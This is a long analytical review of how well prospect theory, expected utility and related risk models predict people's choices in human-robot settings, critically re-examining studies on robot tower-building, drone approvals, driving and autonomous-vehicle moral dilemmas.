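Prospect theory fails partly because it doesn't account for how people's valuation of one gamble depends on the other. Peterson and colleagues found that it did particularly badly on two kinds of choice: those where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and those between likely losses and high uncertainty. For the first kind, the mixture model doesn't use its utility and probability-weighting curves, and instead predicts that a fixed proportion of people will choose the better gamble. Cumulative prospect theory always gives the better gamble a higher value, so it can only explain choices of the worse gamble as random errors.

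CPT also implies that splitting an outcome in two shouldn't change how people value a gamble. If the screen replaces a 2% chance of a collision with a 1% chance of one on the left and a 1% chance of one on the right, and both collisions are worth −100, their CPT weights still add up to 6.2%. (The 1979 rule, which weights them separately, would give 7.9%.) But *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) cites experiments, including a 2020 study by Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger, in which people's valuations changed when the researchers split probability between equal or nearly equal prizes.

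Those experiments challenge CPT's ranking step, because people seem to respond to the number of outcomes as well as to their ranks. According to Zhang and Kjellström, Michael Birnbaum also found in 2004 that CPT couldn't account for several observed patterns, even with well-fitted parameters. CPT can still predict well with little data, as it did for Peterson and colleagues, but that doesn't show that people rank outcomes when they choose.

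An engineer can test for splitting by showing half of the users a collision as one outcome with a 2% chance, and the other half as two outcomes with a 1% chance each. If the two groups choose differently, she shouldn't let the simulator's categories determine which outcomes the screen lists.

People may also choose route B, the long way round, simply because it has one outcome and is easier to evaluate than route A, which has two. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) summarises evidence that complexity leads to mistakes, caution and a preference for simpler options, and discusses models that subtract a penalty for complexity from expected utility. In the route example, a penalty of more than 2.8 points would make a user choose route B even if she valued a collision at −100 and weighed its probability correctly. To test for such a penalty, the engineer could give route B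 two outcomes as well, such as equal chances of +4.9 and +5.1. That would hardly change its value under expected utility or CPT, so a large shift towards route A would suggest that users had been avoiding complexity.

### Is probability weighting about risk?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that complexity also explains much of probability weighting and loss aversion. He described each gamble as 100 boxes, for example 90 containing 25 dollars each and 10 empty. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, she receives the average of all 100 boxes, here 22.50 dollars for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than this average is a mistake.

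In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 gambles, each as a lottery and as a mirror, and made similar errors in both versions. For gains, they overvalued a 10% chance of 25 dollars and undervalued a 90% chance, and they did the same when the boxes paid 10% or 90% of 25 dollars for certain. By one measure, the pattern researchers usually attribute to probability weighting was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. The people who made the largest errors in this direction for mirrors also tended to make them for lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

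Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and concluded that the similarity arose because the experiment confused participants. According to Wu's summary of their argument in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (2025), 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and participants valued better options below worse ones 5 to 10 times as often as in earlier studies. The 25% who made no mistakes on the comprehension questions largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

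Random answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose three quarters of people value a mirror correctly and the rest pick a number at random between 0 and 25 dollars. The average answer for 10% of 25 dollars is then 5 dollars instead of 2.50, because there is more room to err upwards. For 90% of 25 dollars, the average is 20 dollars instead of 22.50, because there is more room to err downwards. On average, people seem to treat 10% as 20% and 90% as 80%, although nobody weights them that way. The median answer is close to correct in both cases.

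The choice between means and medians is central to Oprea's (2025) *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*. He accepts that the median errors for mirrors are at or near zero among participants who made no comprehension mistakes. But their mean errors still follow the prospect-theory pattern in every task he used to measure it, and individual errors in mirrors and lotteries are strongly correlated. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules and gave feedback after mistakes, so one early mistake doesn't mean that someone was still confused when the experiment began.

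Neither statistic settles the dispute. Means are sensitive to random answers, as the calculation shows, while a median can be near zero even when a large minority all err in the same direction. About 75% of the nonzero errors were in the direction of prospect theory, but the limited room for error could also explain some of that. The critics' evidence persuades me that confusion made mirrors and lotteries look more alike than they are, but it doesn't show that careful people value lotteries without making mistakes.

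Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying mistakes in risky choice: Oprea's approach of looking for the same pattern in a riskless task, documenting specific misconceptions, and asking people how confident they are. In their experiments, the three methods identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for which risk attitudes are genuine. So an engineer can't yet use any of them to neatly separate preference from error in how a user weights a collision.

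The engineer may not need to settle this dispute to predict answers on the same kind of screen. Both sides find the prospect-theory pattern in valuations of real lotteries, and CPT can describe it whether it comes from risk or complexity. The cause matters when the display changes. Oprea found that asking for valuations in a different way changed them about four times as much as removing the risk did. If complexity causes much of the distortion, a simpler screen could change a user's apparent weighting function even though the robot's risks stay the same.

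### From money gambles to collisions

The common-ratio test and the rules for a fair test apply directly to robots. The test depends only on the structure of the choices, so an engineer can use any set of outcomes whose probabilities can be scaled down by the same factor. Numbers fitted to money experiments are much less reliable for robots, because those experiments differ from robot use in their stakes, probabilities and repetition.

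In Oprea's experiment, the main gambles were for gains or losses of 25 dollars, and only one participant in five received the result of a choice. He gave people money in advance to cover possible losses, and losing part of a gift isn't much like being hit by a robot. His estimates of loss aversion were between 1.5 and nearly 2, below the standard 2.25. This difference matters little for the two routes, because with the standard weighting functions CPT ranks the longer route higher even with no loss aversion (λ = 1).

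His smallest probability was 10%, and the gambles in Zhang and Kjellström's data had winning chances of 30% to 70%. A model can predict such choices well and still be wrong about a 0.1% risk of an injury. The participants read the odds, whereas a robot's owner often learns them from experience, which can change how much weight she gives a rare event.

Repetition can reverse CPT's prediction even if every parameter is right. With the standard parameters, CPT predicts that a user will refuse one trip through the hallway. If she instead decides once for the next 100 trips, adds up their rewards and compares the total with zero, CPT predicts that she will accept, because it values the hallway at about 320 and the long way round at about 237. The hallway averages two collisions in 100 trips, and it gives a higher total than the long way round if there are four or fewer, which has a probability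 of 95%. Its total is almost never negative, so loss aversion hardly matters. Expected reward favours the hallway in both cases.

Real users may not add up rewards like this, since saving time on 98 trips doesn't undo two collisions. The engineer can check by asking users about one trip, then about a policy for 100 trips, and testing whether one set of CPT parameters predicts both answers. She could also adapt Oprea's mirror by describing a fleet that will make exactly 100 trips, exactly two of which will end in a collision. If users are as cautious about two guaranteed collisions in 100 trips as about a 2% chance of a collision on a single trip, a distorted response to chance probably isn't the main reason for their caution.

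## What people do when they face risk beside a robot

Only a handful of studies have tested how people make risky choices with a robot involved, and most had between 10 and 50 participants. In these studies, expected reward often mispredicts what people choose. The evidence for CPT over expected utility is much weaker, because none of the studies was designed to compare CPT with a fitted utility curve. The clearest evidence for CPT comes from choices in a maze game without a robot.

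### Stopping at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues compared CPT with the noisy-rational model in four experiments. In the first, an online survey, 30 people in the United States chose between risking a 500-dollar ticket at the yellow light and paying a late fee on a rental car.

Each person answered several versions of the question. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time, and the survey gave this chance as a percentage or as a count (of the previous 380 cars that accelerated, 19 met a red light). One version gave no odds. People had eight seconds for each question in the first set and unlimited time in the second. Most of them chose to stop in every version. Stopping was the better choice on average at a 95% risk but the worse one at 5%. When one option was far better on average, people chose it 93% of the time.

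The researchers fitted both models to the share of people who stopped. They measured the gap between the actual and predicted shares with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. They reported its logarithm, so a more negative number means a closer fit. CPT averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. CPT's advantage came from the 5% questions. At 95%, the two models didn't differ significantly.

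The noisy-rational model was bound to do badly on the 5% questions. Most people picked the option with the lower expected reward, as with the certain 100 dollars, so the model could do no better than give each option a 50% chance. Any model that can rank stopping first will beat it, including expected utility if the ticket seems more than 20 times as bad as the late fee.

Loss aversion does not help standard CPT explain the stopping, because both options are losses and it multiplies their values by the same factor. A 5% chance of the ticket costs 25 dollars on average, so stopping is worse on average only if the late fee is higher than that. With the standard parameters, CPT gives the 5% chance a weight of 11.1% and predicts stopping only if the fee is below about 41 dollars.

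People may also have stopped because drivers learn to stop at yellow lights, which would explain why most stopped at both 5% and 95% risk. A stricter test would have been to fit CPT to the answers at one risk and predict the answers at the other. Instead, the paper reports different value and weighting curves for the two risks.

In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues kept the chance of a red light at 95% and varied how often simulated drivers accelerated. CPT could match both careful and reckless drivers, while the noisy-rational model could match only the careful ones. The paper presents this flexibility as a strength, and it does help with prediction, but it also means that fitting one of these behaviours gives CPT little support.

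### Building a tower with a robot arm

In the cup-stacking task, the stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. In the online version, 50 people saw the points and five videos of each tower, then said which they would build.

Most people chose the stable tower. CPT fit their choices better, with a log KL divergence of −8.7 against −1.3 for the noisy-rational model. If these are natural logarithms, a model predicting a 50/50 split would score −1.3 if about 85% of people, or roughly 42 of the 50, chose the same tower. Fifty people choosing at random would produce a split this uneven only about once in a million times, so expected reward does not explain these choices.

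But the average rewards are so close that a slight curve in the utility function reverses the choice. If utility is the number of points raised to some power, any power below 0.97 makes the stable tower better. With a square root, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0. With β at about 0.72, the Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people choose the stable tower 85% of the time, which matches the data as well as CPT could.

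Standard CPT predicts the wrong tower:

| Calculation | Stable tower | Unstable tower | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 20 | 21 | Unstable |
| Square-root utility | 4.5 | 2.0 | Stable |
| CPT value function, true probabilities | 14.0 | 12.0 | Stable |
| Full CPT, standard parameters | 14.0 | 15.7 | Unstable |

The value function alone ranks the stable tower higher. The weighting function then raises the 20% chance of success to 26%, which puts the unstable tower ahead. With the other parameters unchanged, CPT would predict the majority's choice only if γ were above about 0.85, which is close to no distortion.

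A different reference point would also explain the choices. If someone measures gains and losses from the certain 20 points, the unstable tower becomes a 20% chance of gaining 85 and an 80% chance of losing 20. Standard CPT values that gamble at −8.0, against 0 for the stable tower. People may also have overweighted the 20% chance less because they learned it from videos. Kwon and colleagues' model fits because they estimated its parameters from the choices, so the fit doesn't show that people overweight rare events when they work with a robot.

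In the laboratory version, ten members of the Stanford community built towers with a real robot arm. They learned how often the stable and unstable towers fell by practising ten times. They then built one tower with a robot that used the noisy-rational model and one with a robot that used CPT. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to replan. The CPT robot predicted the stable tower and picked up a cup that helped.

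People finished sooner with the CPT robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05). The robot's hand also travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues treated as a sign of less interference and greater safety. They report this difference as significant, but t(9) = 2.24 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.052. Participants felt they worked more efficiently with the CPT robot and marginally preferred it (p < 0.07).

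These results are useful to a robot designer, but they come from the robot's prediction, not from the theory behind it. A robot that assumed a square-root utility would also have predicted the stable tower and reached for the same cup, as would one that predicted people would do what most had done online.

### Thirty draws and fifty people

The test statistics for model accuracy are very large, such as t(29) = −13.1 for the online towers. The 29 degrees of freedom mean that the test compared 30 pairs of numbers, whereas a paired test on 50 people would have 49 degrees of freedom. Kwon and colleagues fitted each model with a sampling algorithm that produces many sets of parameters consistent with the data, and they kept 30 of these sets, which matches the number of pairs.

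The yellow-light survey is harder to check because the number of participants and the number of draws were both 30. Its main test has 239 degrees of freedom, which fits 30 draws for each of the eight versions that stated a risk.

A test on draws measures how consistently the algorithm finds that one model fits the recorded answers better, not whether other people would answer the same way. Keeping 300 draws instead of 30 would roughly triple the t-value without any new answers from participants. The laboratory tests of completion time and distance don't have this problem, because their nine degrees of freedom come from having ten participants.

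### The mazes

Kwon and colleagues tested the models on new choices only in the fourth experiment, a pair of maze games. Each maze had two versions with the same walls but different rewards on the squares. The 17 players could see both sets of rewards and knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first version and a 5% chance of being in the second. They had two minutes to choose a route through each maze.

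The researchers fitted both models to each player's route through one maze, then used them to predict that player's route through the other. CPT explained the new routes better (p < 0.05). This is the fairest comparison in the paper, but it again compares CPT only with expected reward.

Two of the choices show more about the shape of people's preferences. Twelve of the 17 players took a 5% chance of 25 over a certain 2, although the gamble averages only 1.25. Fifteen of the 17 took a certain 0.9, with a 5% chance of 0.1 more, over a reward of 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10. The option they rejected averages 1.0 if the loss replaces the 1.6, or 1.1 if it comes on top of it.

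A utility function that flattens everywhere as rewards grow rules out the first choice, and one that steepens everywhere rules out the second. Of the 17 players, 12 made one choice and 15 made the other, so at least ten made both. Standard CPT predicts both choices. In the first, the 5% chance of 25 is worth 2.2 and the certain 2 is worth 1.8, because the 5% is weighted as if it were 13%. In the second, the riskier option has a negative value because of loss aversion and the extra weight given to the chance of a loss.

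| Choice | Majority | Expected reward | Concave utility | Standard CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 20 or a 20% chance of 105 | Certain 20 | Wrong | Can be right | Wrong |
| Certain 2 or a 5% chance of 25 | Gamble | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| About 0.9 or 1.6 with a 5% risk of losing 10 | About 0.9 | Wrong | Can be right | Right |

CPT can predict all three correctly with one set of parameters, such as α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5 with standard values for the loss parameters. Expected utility needs a curve that steepens for moderate gains, flattens for large ones and is steeper for losses. That shape is odd, though one could also argue that a point in the maze needn't be worth the same as one in the cup-stacking task.

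So the mazes are the best evidence for CPT in these experiments, but not strong evidence. If 17 people chose at random, at least 12 would take the gamble about 7% of the time. The players also had only two minutes to compare routes through two 17-by-15 grids, and Kwon and colleagues expected them to calculate roughly. A player who skimmed the grids for large numbers, headed for the 25 and avoided the −10 would make both choices without weighing a 5% chance.

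### A robot that may push sideways

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a pilot study in which people felt the consequences of their choices. Ten participants held a robot's handle and had half a second to move it to a target 25 centimetres ahead. On each trial, the robot either helped by moving the handle forward or pushed it to the left. Before each trial, the person could relax or prepare for a push by pressing to the right. The researchers set the robot's push at 80% of the greatest force the person could comfortably hold for three seconds, so preparing took real effort.

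A screen showed the chance of a sideways push, which stayed at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% throughout each block of trials. Participants completed the five blocks twice. Half started with the lowest chance and half with the highest. The researchers counted participants as compensating if they pressed with an average force of more than 10 newtons for at least a second before the start.

Five people nearly always compensated, whatever the chance of a push. The other five compensated more often as the chance rose. At a 10% chance, they typically compensated on fewer than 10% of trials, and at 90%, more than half of them compensated on over 90% of trials. Lin and colleagues interpret this as underestimating the 10% chance and overestimating the 90% chance, and call it broadly consistent with CPT, although standard CPT weighting overweights low probabilities and underweights high ones.

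The more basic problem is that how often someone compensates isn't an estimate of how likely she thinks a push is. In Lin and colleagues' model, success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and the effort of compensating costs C. If the chance of a push is p, relaxing is worth (1 − p) − p on average, and compensating is worth 1 − C. The advantage of compensating is therefore

$$2p - C$$

An expected utility maximiser should always compensate when p is above C/2 and never when it is below. If C is 1, the threshold is 50%. At a 30% chance of a push, relaxing is worth 0.4 and compensating is worth 0. Someone who matches the probability, compensating on 30% of trials, averages 0.28. Matching is a mistake under expected utility, so departing from it isn't evidence that someone distorts probabilities.

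When choices are noisy, the threshold becomes a smooth curve. The following table compares matching with two sets of predictions, both using C = 1 and β = 4 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column uses Prelec's weighting function with its parameter set to 0.65.

| Chance of a push | Compensates if matching | Expected utility | CPT weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | 17% | 20% |
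| 50% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 70% | 70% | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 91% |

A person who weighs probabilities correctly would compensate on 4% of trials when the probability is 10% and on 96% when it is 90%, which is the pattern Lin and colleagues attribute to misjudged probabilities. A person with standard CPT weighting would also compensate on fewer than 10% of trials in the first case and more than 90% in the second. We therefore can't infer from the direction of the departures from matching whether people distort probabilities, or in which direction.

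Distorted probabilities aren't needed to explain the behaviour of the other five either. If C is below 0.2, an expected utility maximiser compensates even at a 10% chance of a push. The rules also gave people a reason to avoid failing, because a block ended only after ten successful reaches. In the 90% block, someone who always relaxed would succeed only when the robot helped, and would need about 100 trials on average instead of about ten.

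Lin and colleagues fitted each person's choices with CPT and with a logistic regression on p, the chance of a push, and the two sets of curves looked much alike. The expected utility model above, with noise, is also a logistic regression on p, with an intercept of −βC and a slope of 2β, although Lin and colleagues describe their regression as purely data-driven. The similar fits therefore suggest that expected utility describes these choices about as well as CPT does.

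The regression coefficients have a sensible interpretation for the five people who adjusted to the risk. The chance at which they compensated half the time was between 48% and 57%, which corresponds to an effort cost of about 1.0 to 1.1. For four of the other five, the coefficients imply a negative effort cost, so something besides effort and success must have mattered to them. One participant said, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance". Someone who doesn't trust the robot may not believe the probability on the screen.

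The CPT estimates are harder to interpret. Among the five people who adjusted to the risk, three had weighting curves of the usual shape and two had the opposite shape. Several estimates were at the limits the researchers had set, and the weighting parameters changed considerably when the search started from a different point. Lin and colleagues conclude that they can't claim CPT is the best model for this kind of task, and suggest an experiment in which the models predict different choices. One way would be to vary how much effort compensation takes separately from the chance of a push.

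### Drivers merging into a roundabout

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, used recordings of real traffic instead of an experiment. They studied 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout, with one car waiting to enter and the other already going round. They predicted whether the waiting car would merge ahead of the other or let it pass. Merging is a gamble because the other driver may not slow down.

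The paper argues that CPT can explain driving that expected utility can't, but it doesn't test the two against each other. It compares CPT with a simple rule and a neural network:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Rule based on which car would arrive first | 81.82% |
| CPT | 95.45% |
| Neural network, tested on new pairs of cars | 65% |
| Neural network, tested on new moments from all pairs | 97% |

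The neural network's 97% is misleading because the training and test data both included neighbouring moments from the same two cars. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to 65% on new pairs to overfitting. CPT's advantage over the simple rule isn't evidence for probability weighting, because the rule used only the two arrival times, while the CPT model also used speed, acceleration, smoothness and the distance between the cars. An expected utility model with the same information might have predicted just as well.

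Sun and colleagues estimated a value exponent of 0.98, which makes the value function almost a straight line, and a γ of 0.67. With that γ, a driver would treat a 10% chance as about 17% and a 90% chance as about 76%, close to the standard pattern. But the researchers assumed a formula for the probability that the other car would yield, based on the difference in arrival times, and didn't measure that probability. If the formula gives probabilities that are too extreme, a driver who judges the chances correctly will appear to underweight likely events and overweight unlikely ones.

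The printed CPT formula also seems to have its two decision weights swapped. The outcome in which the other car yields gets the weight that belongs to the outcome in which it doesn't. If this is only a misprint, it doesn't affect the results, but if the software used the same formula, γ can't be interpreted as a distortion of probability.

### A third kind of model

Drivers rarely know the odds of what another car will do, and neither expected utility nor CPT in its usual form accounts for unknown odds. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black pays. No belief about the second urn's mixture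 can explain both preferences, because if red is less than 50% likely, black must be more than 50% likely.

The other main objections to expected utility come from experiments that contradict it, such as Allais's, and from a theorem Matthew Rabin published in 2000. The theorem shows that a utility curve that produces even slight caution about moderate stakes also produces implausibly extreme caution about large ones. This matters for an engineer who wants to fit a curve to small bumps and delays and then use it for collisions.

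Singh and colleagues instead assume that people evaluate risks with a coherent risk measure. This is a rule that converts an uncertain cost into a single number and satisfies four conditions:

1. If one option never costs more than another, it isn't rated as riskier.
2. Adding a certain cost to an option raises its rating by exactly that amount.
3. Doubling every cost doubles the rating.
4. The rating of two costs taken together is no higher than the sum of their separate ratings, so spreading risks never counts against someone.

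When the number of outcomes is finite, every such measure equals the highest average cost across some set of probability distributions. A large set can represent someone who dislikes risk, someone who is unsure of the odds, or both.

The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the probability. For the hallway route, the worst 10% of trips consists of the 2% that end in a collision and another 8% that arrive quickly. Their average reward is −12, so a user who judges routes by the worst 10% of trips takes the long way round, where the reward is always 5. She prefers the long way whenever she averages over less than the worst 44%. At 44%, she in effect multiplies the chance of a collision by 1/0.44, raising it from 2% to about 4.5%.

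CVaR is easier to use with learned rewards than CPT because the engineer doesn't need to find a reference point. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to the value of every route, so the choice stays the same. However, CVaR never values a gamble above its average, so it can't explain why most of the maze players preferred a 5% chance of 25 to a certain 2, or why anyone buys a lottery ticket.

Singh and colleagues asked ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. From about a minute of each person's driving, their software estimated how that person valued the outcomes and which risk measure they used. The estimates ranged from nearly risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. The software predicted people's driving better than a model that assumes drivers are risk-neutral, especially when there was a serious risk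 of a collision.

This is further evidence against expected reward, from people controlling a car rather than answering a survey. The study didn't compare coherent risk measures with a curved utility function or with CPT. It also can't separate drivers' attitudes from their beliefs, because the model assumes drivers know what the leading car might do but not how often it will do it. A driver who stays well back may be especially averse to collisions, or may just expect the car ahead to brake often.

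### When the robot is a teammate or a rival

The studies so far might suggest that people are usually cautious around robots, but the task matters a great deal. UC San Diego describes a study by Aamodh Suresh and colleagues in which people chose a path through a crowded virtual grocery store where some shoppers had COVID-19. They earned a reward for reaching their goal quickly, and they focused on this certain reward instead of weighing the possible infection. By contrast, most people were cautious with the cups, though there too they went for the certain reward.

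A robot's presence may change how much risk people take. *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams* (Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio, 2026) used a version of a standard psychological task in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. People played alone, in collaboration with a small humanoid robot called NAO, or in competition with it. They took more risks with or against the robot than alone. Those who competed burst fewer balloons and scored higher, while those who collaborated took more risk without a similar gain.

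This experiment measures risk-taking by real people, but it wasn't designed to test expected utility or CPT. Neither theory specifies how a robot's company should change a person's choice when the odds and rewards stay the same. CPT could accommodate the result if players use the robot's score as their reference point and see falling behind as a loss. They should then take more risk when behind than when ahead. Expected utility could also accommodate the result if players value beating the robot for its own sake. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to show players the exact chance of a burst and vary the robot's score independently of the player's reward.

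Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang have studied robots that try to account for a partner's attitude to risk. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (2025), they tested a CPT-based method only with simulated partners. Their other 2025 paper, *What If I'm Wrong?*, is about team performance and trustworthiness when a robot models risk sensitivity. Lin and colleagues cite it among studies that have observed distorted probabilities. Better teamwork or greater trust would be a good reason to use such a model. But as with the cup-stacking robot, it wouldn't show that CPT predicts people's choices better than expected utility unless the comparison included a robot that used a fitted utility curve.

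## How people judge the risks a robot takes for them or for others

A user who sends a delivery robot through a hallway gets her parcel sooner, but the robot might hit someone else. An engineer can therefore accurately predict which gambles a person will take for herself and still be wrong about which risks she wants a robot to take.

Suppose a user weighs probabilities correctly and values a collision at −100 when she is the victim. She would accept a 2% chance of being hit in return for the quick trip. But if a stranger faces that 2% risk instead, and she considers the collision more than 2.4 times as bad (a value below −240), she chooses the long way round. An engineer who assumed that both collisions were worth −100 would misread her concern for the stranger as loss aversion or probability weighting.

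Blame can have the same effect. If being blamed for a collision is worth −140 to her, she reaches the same cutoff. The blame she expects may depend on how much control she has. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2019) describes research in which people blamed drivers more than their automated cars when both made mistakes. If that carries over to delivery robots, a user who approves each trip might expect more blame than one who has no control over the trips.

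People may also judge machines by more general rules than they apply to humans. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, participants judged whether a vehicle should swerve when the lives of pedestrians and car occupants were at stake. Their judgements of human drivers depended on whose perspective they took, but those of self-driving cars were similar from every perspective.

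Finally, choosing how a robot behaves often means choosing one setting for many trips. If 1,000 owners each send a robot through the hallway once, at a 2% risk of hitting someone, the robots will hit about 20 people. Someone who would ignore a 2% risk on her own walk to the office might still reject that setting.

### Drones that ask permission

In *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, De Souza, Chanel and colleagues (2020) studied people who decided whether a robot should take a risk. Twenty graduate students supervised three simulated drones in one of two tasks, which looked the same on screen. In one, the drones searched for earthquake victims and had eight first-aid kits to deliver. In the other, they searched for rocks on Mars and had eight containers to put them in.

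When a drone found something, it asked the operator to approve using a kit or a container. It stated the odds either positively (a 60% chance that the kit will be useful) or negatively (a 40% chance that it will be wasted), which may have changed the operator's reference point. The stated chance of success ranged from 1% to 99%. The operator had ten seconds to answer, and not answering counted as a no. Each student completed ten missions of about three minutes, which gave 1,982 answers. Nobody received a reward or learned how many victims the drones had helped.

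Positive wording raised the log-odds of a yes by 0.252 (standard error 0.127), enough to raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from just over 50% to about 62%. The students also said yes more often in the earthquake task, though the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. The paper attributes this difference to emotional commitment.

The published numbers don't agree well. In the regression that estimates the framing effect, raising the stated chance from 0% to 100% only doubles the odds of a yes answer. In the paper's separate curves for each task and wording, the same change raises the share of yes answers from almost none to almost all. The regression's two information criteria also imply that it used about 1,200 answers, not 1,982. I therefore trust the direction of the framing effect more than its size.

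De Souza and colleagues then built a model to predict the answers, using how often people said yes at each stated probability as the weighting function. In the earthquake task with positive wording, this function gives a 10% chance a weight of about 1% and a 50% chance a weight of 91%, the reverse of the standard pattern. But, as in Lin and colleagues' study, a cutoff explains the answers just as well. Operators could be saying yes whenever the chance is above 36%, with occasional errors, without distorting any probabilities.

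The value function depends on the number of kits or containers already used. People said yes more often as this number rose, which the paper explains by saying that they were attached to the kits at first and readier to part with them later. There are simpler explanations. This number counts earlier yes answers, so people who say yes easily account for more of the answers at high counts. Leftover kits also help nobody, and with about ten questions per mission and eight kits, an operator trying to help as many victims as possible would need to refuse only about two requests.

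The model predicted about 82% of answers in the earthquake task and 83% in the Mars task. The paper's tables also show how often a program that always predicts yes would have been right:

| Task | Stated odds | Model | Always predicting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | All | 82% | 65% |
| Earthquake | 40–60% | 76% | 76% |
| Mars | All | 83% | 55% |
| Mars | 40–60% | 72% | 59% |

The model beats a constant guess overall, but in the earthquake task it does no better than one for odds between 40% and 60%, where answers are hardest to predict. Much of its success at other odds could come from predicting that people refuse bad odds and accept good ones. If the separate curves describe individual answers and the odds were evenly spread, a single cutoff for each task and wording would correctly predict about 88% of answers in the earthquake task and 90% in the Mars task.

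De Souza and colleagues didn't fit an expected-utility model, which would also predict such a cutoff, so their results don't show that prospect theory explains the operators' choices. They also chose the test answers at random, so the model had usually been trained on other answers from the same people, and the results don't show that it would work for a new operator. The researchers hope to use the model to pick the wording that gets the desired answer, which raises an ethical question as well as a technical one.

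### Five road workers or one

Surveys about automated cars ask more directly what a machine should do. Most early surveys assumed that each option would certainly kill someone. Krügel and Uhl (2022) added probabilities in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*. They surveyed 1,011 people in the United States, each of whom judged one scenario. Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), reports the results by scenario.

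In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Of those asked, 92% wanted to divert it. In other versions, the five had some chance of escaping. Fewer people chose to divert the trolley as that chance grew, but 49% still did when it reached 80%.

In another set of scenarios, an empty self-driving car at a point where the road narrowed could endanger either five road workers on one side or a single worker on the other. The single worker's risk was always 1%, while the group's was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. When the risks were equal, 90% of people chose to endanger the single worker. This share fell as the group's risk fell, and the answers were almost the same as in the trolley scenarios.

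The following table compares the harm of endangering the group with that of endangering the single person. A ratio above 1 means that endangering the group is worse. The CPT columns use the standard parameters and treat each death as a loss of 1.

| Group's risk relative to the single person's | Expected deaths | CPT, trolley | CPT, road workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
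| 50% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A robot that minimised the chance of an accident would endanger the group whenever the group's risk was lower than the single person's. No clear majority wanted this in any of the trolley scenarios. If people cared only about the worst case, nearly everyone would protect the group in every scenario. The expected number of deaths explains the answers better, since people split almost evenly when both options had the same expected number of deaths.

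But each person judged only one scenario, so we can't tell whether individuals weighed the number of deaths against the odds. Up to half might always protect the group, with the rest switching at different points. Endangering the group also never reduced expected deaths in these scenarios. Testing a 0.1% risk to the group would have shown whether people still protect the larger group when doing so causes more deaths on average.

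The road-worker risks are a hundredth of the trolley risks, so comparing them is a version of the common-ratio test. Expected utility ranks the options the same way in both. Under standard CPT, endangering the group looks worse in the road-worker version, as the last row shows. If the chance of a choice depends on the ratio in the table, and 90% protect the group in the first row, CPT predicts that 52% would protect it in the last trolley scenario and 63% in the last road-worker scenario. With only about 100 people per scenario, the surveys could easily have missed that difference, so the similar answers count only slightly against the standard weighting function.

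The survey answers are a bigger problem for the usual model of noise. Suppose we set β in the Bradley-Terry formula so that it predicts 90% of people will prefer one certain death to five. If each person's risk of death is 1% instead, the difference in expected deaths shrinks from 4 to 0.04, and the formula predicts that only 50.5% will protect the group, but 90% did in the survey. People seem to compare the relative sizes of the risks, so an engineer who combines questions about large and small risks shouldn't assume that β is the same for both.

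### How close to drive

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the choice between two options with a slider. A representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany placed a self-driving car at one of 99 positions between two other vehicles. Moving closer to a vehicle increased the chance of hitting it, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total chance of a collision, which red bars on the screen showed.

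People kept the car further from the vehicle with more passengers. When one vehicle carried five people and the other carried one, they kept an empty self-driving car about 9 steps further from the fuller vehicle than when each carried one person, according to the fitted line. They therefore accepted a higher chance of a collision to make a severe one less likely.

This is what a person minimising expected deaths would do, but we can't tell whether the participants moved the car by the right amount. If each step towards a vehicle increases the chance of hitting it by about 10%, a shift of 9 steps minimises expected deaths. They moved the car too far if the chance rises faster, and not far enough if it rises more slowly. They saw bars instead of percentages, so we can't use their answers to tell whether expected utility or CPT fits better.

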